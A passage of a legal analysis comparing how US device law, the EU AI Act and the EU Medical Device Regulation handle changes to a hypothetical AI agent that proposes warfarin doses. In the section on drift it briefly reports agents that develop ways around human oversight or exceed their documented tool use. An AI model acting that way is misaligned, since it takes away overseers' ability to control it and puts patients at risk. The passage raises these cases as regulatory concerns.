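The difference over purpose follows from the grammar of Article 3(23), which excludes all planned changes. A manufacturer could perhaps have its agent assessed for adults now and for children from next year. This may matter little in practice, because the manufacturer would need the evidence about children from the start.

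Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A manufacturer that describes forty possible changes does more work at the start and less later. But a sentence such as "the tools may change" should not be enough, because Annex IV calls for details and test reports. The class of tools with a fixed test, which might work in a US plan, would be a better candidate here.

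### Documented choices and gradual drift

Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of agent behaviour. They regard choosing tools from a documented catalogue and retrieving documents as normal operation, because neither modifies the model's weights or the system's architecture. This holds only if the provider foresaw the behaviour, tested and documented it, and assessed its risks. Learning after sale, for instance by retraining on users' reactions, may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. Gradual drift that nobody planned is hard to classify.

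Their conclusion about tool choice seems right, but a change to the weights or architecture is a poor test of substantial modification, because Article 3(23) concerns changes to the whole system. A new tool description changes neither, yet it redirected most of GPT-4.1's calls in experiments by Faghih and colleagues. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes new external tools, new data sources, revised prompts and reconfigured safeguards. The warfarin agent's choice among its four documented tools is therefore normal operation, but adding a fifth tool is a change that the manufacturer must assess if it did not plan for it in advance. Similarly, retrieving a protocol is normal operation, while adding one to the index changes the system. The manufacturer can plan for such additions by specifying who may make them and which tests the agent must then pass.

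Suppose the warfarin agent kept a memory of past cases, and doctors often overruled its more cautious doses. Over a year, its behaviour might drift so that it consulted the guidelines less and less. Nannini and colleagues also mention agents that discover new ways to use tools, combine tools to go beyond their documented purpose, or develop ways around human oversight. EU product law expects separate, identifiable changes, but such agents adapt continuously. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

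The Act's text resolves part of this tension. Nannini and colleagues ask whether an agent that drifts while in use has been "made available" again, as the Blue Guide's test requires. But Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the current deployer simply continues to use the system. Article 12 also implies that events during use can lead to a substantial modification, since it requires logs that help identify such events. It is still unclear when drift becomes a substantial modification, because no single day's drift in the memory example would look like a change worth reporting and the Act does not set a threshold.

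### The proposed remedy

Nannini and colleagues want providers to treat an agent's running state as part of its architecture and give it version numbers. The provider would:

- save snapshots of the tool catalogue, memory and policy settings at set intervals
- continuously compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour at the conformity assessment
- set thresholds beyond which drift automatically triggers a reassessment
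- follow a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the definition in Article 3(23).

This remedy is sound engineering, and it would help a provider distinguish a changed memory from ordinary randomness. But the paper is a legal analysis, so it does not test the remedy or specify the thresholds. Rare failures would be hard to catch this way. A hospital with 50 warfarin cases a day would need about eight months of data in each period to detect that skipped interaction checks had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. It would be simpler to give a dosing agent no lasting memory, or to clear its memory regularly, which would remove one cause of drift.

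Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies cannot currently put high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that if a provider can't detect when its agent leaves the range of behaviour that the assessment covered, it can't meet the duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

This claim was premature as a statement about current law, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. It is more persuasive as a reading of what the Act will require, because Article 15 requires consistent performance and Article 12 requires traceability. But Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider that keeps full traces and regularly repeats its tests could probably comply without detecting every small shift.

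Their interpretation of the human oversight requirement is also stricter than the Act's text. In their view, a provider can comply only with infrastructure that assigns every proposed action a level of oversight and records the responsible person's decision and reasons. Taken literally, that could require a person to decide on each of the warfarin agent's database queries. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risks, so it might well be enough for a doctor to review the proposed dose together with the trace.

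### Suppliers of tools and components

A manufacturer can't manage these changes without help from its suppliers. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council added the explicit mention of AI models in 2026. The article therefore covers the suppliers of both the foundation model and the interaction database, even if the database is not a medical device.

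Article 25(4) does not mention notice of updates. But a manufacturer that doesn't know about a model update can't judge whether it is a substantial modification, so there is a strong argument that the agreement must require the supplier to give notice. A small medical software company may be unable to get such terms from a much larger model supplier.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The developers of an open-source dose calculator, for example, owe the manufacturer no assistance under this article, but the manufacturer can inspect the code and keep a fixed copy. The exemption does not extend to general-purpose AI models, so the developer of a freely downloadable foundation model still needs an agreement. That developer seems unlikely to sign one with everyone who builds a high-risk product on the model.

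This article is hard to apply to an agent that finds new tools online while treating a patient, because nobody could sign agreements with their suppliers in time. Nannini and colleagues add that the European standards being drafted do not cover agents that connect to tools outside their original catalogue.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it:

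- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that adds a protocol to the warfarin agent's index, within limits the manufacturer planned for, does none of these. If its staff connect their own genetic dosing tool, which the manufacturer never foresaw, the hospital may have made a substantial modification and taken on the duty to have the agent reassessed. It is less clear whether changing a system's settings counts as a substantial modification. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the supplier's interface to lower the score that job applicants need to be shortlisted. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

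A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to propose warfarin doses gives it a new purpose, and may become the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital's status is less clear if a few doctors occasionally ask the same chatbot for a second opinion. Schnurr discusses similar cases in recruitment and universities, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers.

Read literally, the Act makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider. A company that updates its foundation model might therefore become the provider of the warfarin agent and many other products. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. A regulator would more likely blame the manufacturer for relying on a model that could change without notice.

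When another party becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate with it. Since the Omnibus, this expressly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. That option suits the maker of a general chatbot, but not the manufacturer of the warfarin agent, because the agent is already high-risk. Schnurr also finds no direct duty for third parties to tell the original provider about a modification, so the manufacturer might not learn about the hospital's genetic dosing tool until something went wrong.

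### Dates, standards and guidance

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. They replaced the original general date of 2 August 2026 with fixed later ones:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
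| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit AI Act duties where product law protects people equally well |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for regulated products, including medical devices |

The Parliament had wanted to put medical devices mainly under their own law, but the final text did this only for machinery. A further reform, which Parliament's health committee backed in December 2026, may still do it for devices. In the meantime, the Commission has a new power to limit the duties in Article 25 and the requirements on matters such as accuracy and logging, but the power does not cover Article 43(4). Even so, if the Commission removed a requirement for devices, a change that affected only that requirement would presumably no longer count as a substantial modification.

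If one unit of a product model is lawfully on sale before the new duties begin, the manufacturer may keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and then change the design as little as possible, which could delay useful improvements such as a more complete interaction database. An agent that depends on a hosted foundation model may not keep the exemption for long, because the supplier will eventually replace the foundation model.

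Harmonised standards would make compliance easier, because the Act presumes that providers who follow them meet the corresponding requirements. Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and the others were still in development. Nannini and colleagues expect that even the finished set will not cover agents that delegate to other agents or build up memory between sessions.

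Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines, which it describes as non-binding, cover only classification, and it plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers (European Commission, 2026). It intended to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The planned guidelines on substantial modification matter more for agents. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and don't qualify, and that the AI Office write them for engineers as well as lawyers. The warfarin agent's manufacturer could use such lists to check whether a new tool description needs a fresh assessment or only an entry in its records.

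## Change approval under the EU Medical Device Regulation

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the warfarin agent's manufacturer needs approval in Europe only under the MDR, which has applied since May 2021. The MDR has no explicit procedure for approving future changes in advance. Official guidance partly fills this gap, and a proposed revision would add such a procedure.

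### When software is a device

Software is a device under the MDR if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national authorities' representatives, publishes non-binding guidance on borderline cases. Under its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, programs that only store, transmit or search for data are not devices, nor are programs that don't serve individual patients. The warfarin agent is a device because it works out treatment for a particular person.

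The MDR has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support. Such software has a clear medical purpose under the MDR, according to *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer that redesigned its agent to list several doses, hoping to avoid FDA review, would therefore still have to comply with device law in Europe.

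The agent's tools may also be devices. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Snitem* case that a software function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The case arose under the directive that the MDR replaced, but the MDR's definition is, if anything, broader. A database that only lists known interactions is more like a reference book. Since the warfarin agent sends it only two drug names, the supplier could reasonably argue that the database is not a device. The agent itself does the check on this patient, and its manufacturer is responsible for that check.

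### Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes, and Rule 11 in its Annex VIII assigns most software to one of them:

| Class | Software in this class |
|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or an irreversible decline in health |
| IIb | Informs decisions that may cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
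| IIa | Informs other decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other bodily processes |
| I | All other software |

Read literally, Rule 11 puts the warfarin agent in class III, because a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed. But a bad enough decision about almost any treatment can kill someone, so this reading would leave little software in the lower classes. MDCG 2019-11 provides a more workable grid, which combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output to the decision. An agent that proposes doses for stable patients would probably be in class IIb, because it directly guides treatment of a serious but not critical condition. It could be in class III if the manufacturer also intended it for patients who are bleeding.

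The guidance isn't binding, so a cautious reviewer could still choose the higher class. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026), a review of academic articles, lists ambiguity in Rule 11 among the complaints it found. The examples below assume class IIb.

### What a notified body examines

Manufacturers certify most class I software themselves, but higher classes need a notified body. Whether a device needs a notified body also determines whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk. But MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on applying the two laws together, explains that high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR (MDCG, 2025).

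The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical documentation, which covers the software's design, risks, tests and clinical evidence. The MDR also has a general requirement, especially relevant to agents, that software be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. An agent that calls its tools in a different order on each run could plausibly meet this requirement if it always proposes a suitable dose, but probably not if it sometimes skips the interaction check. A notified body would therefore have good reason to ask for repeated runs of the same cases.

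However, the notified body might not examine the agent's documentation before the agent is sold. Before issuing a certificate, it must assess at least one representative device from each generic group for class IIb, and one from each category for class IIa. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to AI devices. If the warfarin agent is the company's only product, it will be the sample. But if the company also sells a fixed dose calculator in the same group, the notified body could pick the calculator. A sensible reviewer would choose the agent, because it is harder to assess, and sample other devices in later years.

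Once the AI Act's duties apply to devices, the notified body will check compliance with those duties in the same assessment. It can then request full access to the training and test data where relevant and, as a last resort, to the trained model. A manufacturer that rents its foundation model can provide neither unless the supplier cooperates.

A hospital that builds a dosing agent for its own patients may not need a notified body. The MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, on several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. MDCG concludes that these devices are not high-risk under the AI Act, but it plans further guidance on them because of the risks they may carry.

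### Which changes need approval

Annex IX, which sets out the usual assessment route for software, treats changes to the company's procedures separately from changes to the device. Annex VII adds rules for the notified body's contracts with manufacturers. Together they work roughly as follows:

| Type of change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| A change that cannot affect safety, performance or the conditions of use | Assess it and record it in the quality management system |
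| A substantial change to the quality management system or the range of devices it covers | Report the plan to the notified body, which assesses it and, if satisfied, adds a supplement to the certificate |
| A change to a class III device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use | Report the plan and obtain approval, through either a supplement or a new assessment |
| A change to the approved design or intended purpose of a class IIa or IIb device | Follow the contract with the notified body, which must provide for prior approval and a way of judging how significant changes are |

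Replacing clinicians with an AI judge in the tests before each release would probably be a substantial change to the quality management system, even if the agent stayed the same.

The rule for class III devices, in section 4.10 of Annex IX, covers any change that "could affect" safety or performance. This is broader than the US rule for devices with a 510(k), which covers a change only if its possible effect is significant. Section 4.10 refers to a certificate that a notified body issues for an individual device's technical documentation. Most class IIb software doesn't get this certificate, because the notified body only samples its documentation. For the warfarin agent, many details of change approval would therefore be in a contract that outsiders are unlikely to see.

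Two notified bodies might treat the same edit to a tool description differently. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the MDR, cites an official evaluation that found notified bodies and national authorities do not apply the law consistently enough. In May 2026, the Commission adopted an implementing regulation to make assessments more predictable and consistent. The industry association MedTech Europe welcomed it in its newsletter, *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

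Annex IX is written for changes that the manufacturer plans and can report beforehand. An overnight update by a foundation model supplier is not such a change. The manufacturer is still responsible for it, because its quality management system must cover the selection and control of suppliers. The agent's selection of tools at run time is a matter for the original assessment, as it is under US law and the AI Act.

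### Older devices and "significant changes"

Device companies also use the term "significant change", which belongs to a separate, temporary rule. A device certified under the directives that preceded the MDR may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on its class and other conditions. One condition is that the manufacturer makes no significant change to the device's design or intended purpose.

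Under MDCG 2020-3, significant software changes include a modified architecture, a changed algorithm, a new diagnostic or treatment feature, and automatic control in place of a user's input. Corrections of minor errors and security updates are generally not significant.

A significant change to an older device ends its special status, so the changed version needs full certification under the MDR. This is harsher than Annex IX, under which a manufacturer with an MDR certificate can often obtain a supplement and keep selling the changed device. The maker of an old warfarin calculator would need full certification if it added a language model that chose when to run the formula.

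The warfarin agent is a new product that needs to comply with the MDR from the start, so MDCG 2020-3 does not apply to it. If its manufacturer used the lists in that guidance to decide which changes to report under Annex IX, it could overlook a rewritten tool description that changes the agent's behaviour.

### Changes under two laws

MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, restates the AI Act's exemption for changes to a learning system that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance. More surprisingly, it adds that these changes should not count as changes to the certified device under section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX.

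Having the notified body approve planned changes in advance comes close to a US predetermined change control plan. The MDR contains no such procedure, but its text can accommodate this because the notified body still approves the change, only earlier than usual. MDCG wants the plan to specify the changes clearly, describe the expected performance and include ways to validate later changes. It also wants the planned changes to be "adaptable to the device's evolving nature", which is hard to combine with specifying them clearly. A plan that defines a class of interaction databases and a fixed test for each new one might satisfy both demands.

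It is unclear whether MDCG's answer helps the warfarin agent, whose model does not learn after sale. There is little reason to accept a planned change that a model makes by itself and reject one that a person makes and tests. But a notified body could still reject the latter, because the answer is framed around learning systems and isn't binding. Freyer and colleagues' comparison of the regimes still lists the MDR as having no explicit mechanism for such plans.

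The guidance is much less helpful when a change matters under only one of the laws. MDCG states that "substantial modification" has its own meaning under the AI Act, so a manufacturer can't assume that the MDR's test will give the same result. *MDCG 2025-6*, an explanation by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, concludes that companies need two separate tests in their change procedures.

Suppose the warfarin agent's manufacturer deletes the tool calls from the trace to save storage but keeps the final dose. The doses stay the same, so the change might not need approval under the MDR. It could still be a substantial modification under the AI Act, because it affects compliance with the logging requirement. Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the interaction database with a more complete one. The new database could affect the agent's performance, so the notified body may have to approve the change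 under the MDR. If the agent still meets every AI Act requirement and keeps its intended purpose, the change may not be a substantial modification.

If a change counts as a substantial modification, the AI Act would require a new conformity assessment, which for a device follows the MDR's procedure. The notified body could therefore have to assess a change that the manufacturer would only have to record under the MDR alone. MDCG doesn't settle whether the notified body could examine only the logs or would have to reopen the whole assessment. It won't address how the AI Act's test applies to devices until the Commission has published its guidelines on substantial modification.

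### The proposed revision

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would write change control plans into the MDR. Notified bodies would have to sort changes to devices and quality management systems into three groups:

- changes that the manufacturer can make without telling the notified body first
- changes that it must report but can make without waiting for approval
- changes that need approval first.

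Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* explains that manufacturers could then make the planned changes without new approval. Unlike MDCG's answer, the proposal does not limit these plans to devices that learn, so the warfarin agent could have one.

The benefits could take time to appear because the new rules would be in Annex VII, which sets requirements for notified bodies. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and perhaps their contracts with manufacturers. Two notified bodies could again disagree about which tool changes a plan may include.

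Other parts of the proposal would reduce outside scrutiny. Some software would move to a lower risk class, and notified bodies would have a smaller role in assessing class IIa and IIb devices. Certificates would no longer expire after at most five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk. Hospitals could pass devices they had built to other institutions if patient safety or public health justified it. Planned changes to an agent would be easier to make, but there would be fewer independent checks on whether the manufacturer had tested them properly.

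The proposal would also move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission could set AI requirements under device law. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification would no longer apply directly to the warfarin agent, so its manufacturer would have a single test for changes unless the Commission introduced another. MedTech Europe, which failed to get a sector-specific approach in the May 2026 deal on the AI Act, is now pressing for one in the MDR revision.

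The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has backed it, but the full Parliament and the national governments must still agree on a final version. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, gives early 2027 as the expected date for Parliament to vote on its position. At that point, governments broadly supported the proposal but had not settled a common position. Several favoured limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices, and several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications.

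The Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year, but it did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that there were no viable alternatives. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, 199 came from companies, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. They are good evidence that manufacturers find the rules expensive, but much weaker evidence that patients would be equally safe with fewer checks.

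### What researchers criticise

Semedo and colleagues searched four databases in February 2026 and found 4,110 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they kept 70 articles published between 2018 and 2025. They extracted 261 challenges and 113 recommendations and sorted them into five areas. The largest area was the regulatory framework, with 110 challenges from 62 articles, including overlaps between the MDR and the AI Act and the lack of harmonised standards for AI devices. Some companies use FDA guidance to help with the European process.

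Eighteen articles raised problems with certification. They criticised notified bodies for competing for customers while performing a public role, and warned that too few could assess AI. Semedo and colleagues describe predetermined change control plans, together with stronger monitoring after sale, as the most promising approach to managing changes. The articles identified problems with oversight and monitoring within certification but offered no recommendations on them.

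These counts measure what academics write about, not how often a problem occurs or how much harm it does. The review excluded conference papers and non-English work, and the researchers acknowledge that manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities may be underrepresented. All the articles predate the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

### Whether the existing rules suffice

The MDR already requires more than a single examination before sale. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) stress that the regulation is "not purely static", because manufacturers must keep collecting evidence and respond to problems. Notified bodies must also audit the manufacturer at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years, including visits to suppliers where appropriate. During an annual audit, a notified body could compare the agent's current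 configuration with the approved one and ask for the tests to be rerun.

Because the requirements are general, they can cover an agent without naming it. Reliability, control of suppliers and safe interaction with other software are existing duties. Some of the researchers in Semedo's review therefore prefer detailed guidance to new legislation, since authorities can revise guidance faster. For the warfarin agent, MDCG could extend its answer on planned changes to cover devices that don't learn, and publish examples involving tools, prompts and document indexes. That would solve much of the manufacturer's problem without new legislation.

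Guidance cannot, however, increase the number or expertise of notified bodies, and audits are annual, while a model supplier may release several versions a year. Lee and colleagues warn that Europe's emphasis on checks before sale can also leave outdated models in clinical use. This harms patients if a newer model would have caught an interaction that the old one missed. Their paper is a perspective article, so it doesn't measure how often such delays happen.

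Freyer and colleagues' more basic criticism is that current rules treat each device as a separate product. This matters most for a system that coordinates several devices and many patients across an intensive care unit, because its behaviour depends on how the parts work together. The warfarin agent is an easier case, since one manufacturer can define its four tools as parts of a single product and test them together. If the hospital later connected the warfarin agent to another company's agent for prescribing antibiotics, each product could keep a valid certificate even though no notified body had assessed the two together.

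## One agent and seven changes under the three sets of rules

Suppose the warfarin agent has passed review in the United States and Europe with four tools, one version of its foundation model and one index of guidelines. Over the next year, seven things happen that could alter the doses it proposes.

The comparison below assumes that FDA authorised the agent through De Novo, that the agent is a class IIb device under the MDR, and that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply in their present form. In the US, whether a change needs approval depends on how it could affect safety or effectiveness. Under the AI Act, it depends on whether the change has unplanned effects on the agent's compliance or purpose. Under the MDR, it depends on the manufacturer's contract with its notified body.

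Those thresholds are settled law, but how they apply to agents is mostly unsettled. In the tables, "settled" means binding text answers the question, "inference" means an answer follows reasonably from the text or from official guidance, and "open" means more than one answer is defensible.

| Is it legally a change, and does it need approval? | US device law | EU AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses approved tools in an untested order | Not a change, so no approval (inference) | Not a change, so no approval (inference) | Not a change, so no approval (inference) |
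| Someone refreshes the guideline index | A change that usually needs only a record (inference) | A change, but no new assessment if planned (inference) | A change that usually needs only a record (inference) |
| The interaction database's supplier changes its content | Open: the content may be part of the device or outside data | Open, for the same reason | Open, for the same reason |
| The model supplier updates the model | A change that probably needs a 510(k) unless a plan covers it (inference) | A change that needs a new assessment if it is unplanned and affects compliance (inference) | A change that probably needs prior approval (inference) |
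| The manufacturer adds a tool | A change (settled) that probably needs a 510(k) unless a plan covers it (inference) | A change (settled), but no new assessment if planned (inference) | A change (settled) that probably needs prior approval (inference) |
| A hospital connects its own tool | A change (inference), but who must file is open | A change (inference); if it is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider and needs a new assessment (settled) | A change (inference); the hospital may take on the manufacturer's duties (settled), unless the in-house exemption applies (open) |
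| The agent finds and uses a tool from an open directory | Open; no approval could arrive in time | Open; no approval could arrive in time | Open; no approval could arrive in time |

| Who must notice, and can the manufacturer plan for it? | Who must notice | US change control plan | AI Act initial assessment | MDR, by agreement with the notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested order | Manufacturer, from traces (inference) | Does not apply; the original review must cover it (inference) | Must cover it (inference) | The original assessment must cover it (inference) |
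| Refreshed index | Manufacturer, and the hospital if it edits the index (inference) | Can cover it (inference) | Can cover it (inference) | Open for an agent that does not learn |
| New database content | Manufacturer; the supplier only if the contract says so (inference) | Can cover it if the manufacturer can delay the update (inference) | Can cover it (inference) | Open for an agent that does not learn |
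| Updated model | Manufacturer; the supplier only if the contract says so (inference) | Can cover it if the manufacturer can delay the update (inference) | Can cover it (inference) | Open for an agent that does not learn |
| Manufacturer's new tool | Manufacturer (settled) | Can cover a narrow class of tools (inference) | Can cover it (inference) | Open for an agent that does not learn |
| Hospital's tool | Hospital; whether it must tell the manufacturer is open | Only through a connection that the manufacturer specified (inference) | Only through a connection that the manufacturer specified (inference) | Open for an agent that does not learn |
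| Directory tool | Manufacturer, through automatic checks (inference) | Open | Open | Open |

### Approved tools in an untested order

A patient arrives with a long list of medicines. The agent searches the guidelines first, queries the interaction database twice and then goes back to the patient record, a sequence that did not occur in any test case.

All three regimes regulate changes to a product, which means comparing the product before and after. Here the model, prompts, tools and documents are the same, so the product has not changed. Similarly, a warfarin calculator does not change when an unusual patient's data triggers a rarely used branch of its formula.

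The best counterargument comes from the AI Act's preamble, which exempts automatic adaptations by learning systems only if the provider determined them in advance (European Commission, *Recital 128*). An agent that finds a new order of calls is arguably adapting how it carries out its function. But the recital concerns systems that continue to learn, whose adaptations last, and the warfarin agent keeps nothing from one case to the next. If the manufacturer replayed an old case, the agent would be as likely to take each route as it was on the day of its assessment. For an agent with a lasting memory, those probabilities might have changed, which makes its drift much harder to classify.

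Nannini and colleagues treat tool selection as normal operation only if the provider foresaw and tested it. On a literal reading, an untested order fails that condition. But nobody could test all 5,461 sequences, so the manufacturer must test how the agent chooses. *Beyond Component Testing* argues that validation must "characterize acceptable variation, not only exact reproducibility". The manufacturer might declare, for example, that any order is acceptable as long as the agent checks the full list of medicines for interactions before it proposes a dose. A reviewer could then examine how often the agent breaks that rule.

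The first assessment has to find the agent's bad tool choices because none of the change rules requires another review unless someone changes the agent. If the reviewer doesn't discover that the agent often skips the surgical protocol, the agent can go on skipping it. The manufacturer may learn of the problem from complaints, and must then correct a defect in the original design. The correction, such as a new sentence in the prompt, is a change and may need approval.

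### A refreshed guideline index

The hospital replaces its 2021 warfarin protocol with the 2026 version. This changes the authorised configuration, but most such updates will be too minor to need approval.

They are also easy to plan for. The manufacturer can name the publishers whose documents it accepts, require the removal of superseded versions, and specify the test cases the agent must pass before a new index goes live.

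The main danger is that a new document extends the agent's use beyond what was intended. Patients with mechanical heart valves often need a higher INR than patients with an irregular heartbeat. If reviewers assessed the agent only for irregular heartbeat, adding a protocol on heart valves could lead it to propose doses for patients outside its intended use. A US change control plan cannot authorise this wider use. The manufacturer would need software that blocks dose proposals for such patients, whatever the index contains.

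Leaving the index alone is also unsafe. Its advice becomes more outdated each year, but none of the three change rules applies because the index itself has not changed.

### New content in the interaction database

The supplier downgrades the warning for one antibiotic from "serious" to "moderate". The agent reads the milder warning and proposes a higher dose than it would have the day before.

Whether the device has changed depends on what counts as part of it. A patient's INR also alters the dose, but nobody calls a new INR a modification, because it is an input. The interaction database is more like a component, since the manufacturer chose it and every patient's dose may depend on it. But its content belongs to another company and changes as medical knowledge does. The manufacturer can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its documentation whether the content is part of the device. Treating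 it as outside data would avoid some approvals, but a reviewer should then ask how the agent performs when the data are wrong.

The AI Act's rule on supplier contracts applies on either view. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page covers tools and services that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by arguing that its database remains separate. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which would help a small manufacturer with little bargaining power.

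A contract works only if the supplier keeps to it, so the manufacturer also needs its own check. A database is much easier to check than a language model. Software could send it the same 500 pairs of drugs every night and compare the replies with the previous night's. If the supplier changed the entry for one of those pairs during the day, a hospital with 50 warfarin cases a day would treat at most 50 patients before the check caught it.

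Holding every update until the agent has passed its tests would be safer, but it would also delay warnings about newly discovered interactions. The manufacturer could let new warnings through at once and hold only deletions and downgrades. This also has a risk, because many new warnings at once might make the agent propose doses that are too low, and patients could have strokes.

Schnurr suggests borrowing a method from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The method is to check whether an update introduces new risks or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. Downgrading a warning could well make a known risk more likely, but correcting a spelling would not.

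### A new version of the foundation model

The model makes all of the agent's choices, so an update could alter every route at once. All three regimes would very probably treat the update as a change to the product, whoever made it. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a recruitment system replaces its underlying general-purpose model, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Schnurr concludes that the legal answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A manufacturer is therefore in a much better position if its documentation covers newer versions that pass a fixed set of dosing cases than if it doesn't mention them, but only if the manufacturer can keep the new version away from patients until it passes.

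The supplier may also run two versions at once. Schnurr describes how companies test updated models by randomly sending them some users' requests. If the supplier sent 5% of individual requests to the new version and the warfarin agent made five requests per case, about 23% of cases would involve the new version at some step (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Act doesn't clearly settle whether such a trial is research or use of a modified system. The contract for a medical product should forbid these trials.

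Before the 2026 amendments to the AI Act passed, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. One gap remains, as Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that forbids others to turn its AI system into a high-risk one must still help a manufacturer that uses the system as a component.

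### A tool from the manufacturer

The manufacturer adds a fifth tool, which reads the hospital's operating schedule so that the agent knows who is about to have surgery. The existing rules suit this change best, because the manufacturer decides on it, knows its purpose and can choose the release date.

The manufacturer still has to test the whole agent again, because adding a fifth tool raises the number of possible sequences of up to six calls from 5,461 to 19,531. The agent may also start to rely on the schedule and stop looking for surgery in the patient record, where emergency operations might appear first.

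The three regimes differ most over whether a manufacturer can get the tool approved in advance. An FDA change control plan could probably include it, since FDA accepts a few new types of input. In Europe, there is some doubt about whether advance approval is available for an agent that doesn't learn, because the explicit exemptions on the European Commission's *Article 43* page and in MDCG's guidance mention only systems that learn. A manufacturer that wants to release the tool everywhere on the same day may have to wait for its notified body.

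### A tool from the hospital

A hospital connects its own genetic dosing tool to the agent. If this is a substantial modification under the AI Act, the hospital becomes the provider of the altered agent and must have it assessed, which few hospitals could easily manage. The manufacturer would then stop being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remain responsible for every other hospital's copy.

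The MDR leads to a similar result. Under its Article 16, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. The hospital could claim the exemption for in-house devices only if no equivalent product met its patients' needs. In the US, a company that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a "remanufacturer", with duties of its own. It is unclear whether FDA would apply this definition to a hospital that connects software for its own patients.

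The manufacturer may never find out, because the hospital seems to have no direct duty to tell it. Schnurr warns that even a provider with few customers may see little of how they use its system. An unfamiliar tool will show up in the traces if the agent runs on the manufacturer's servers, but the manufacturer may receive no traces if it runs inside the hospital.

Its two practical options are to lock the catalogue so that nobody else can add a tool, or to publish a specification and an acceptance test for hospital tools and include both in its original assessment. With the second option, a tool that meets the specification and passes the test is a planned change.

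### A tool from an open directory

A patient has just started a new antifungal drug that the interaction database doesn't list. The agent searches a public directory of tools, finds one advertised as covering the drug, and sends it the patient's list of medicines. The tool reports that there is no interaction.

There are two ways to describe the use of a new tool legally, and both cause problems. If reviewers assessed an agent that searches the directory, using a new tool is ordinary run-time selection and needs no approval. But the first assessment must then cover every tool that anyone might add to the directory, which is impossible. If each new tool instead counts as a change to the configuration, the manufacturer must assess that change while the patient waits.

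The AI Act requires a written contract with each supplier, which would rule out most such tools. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but they may still be wrong.

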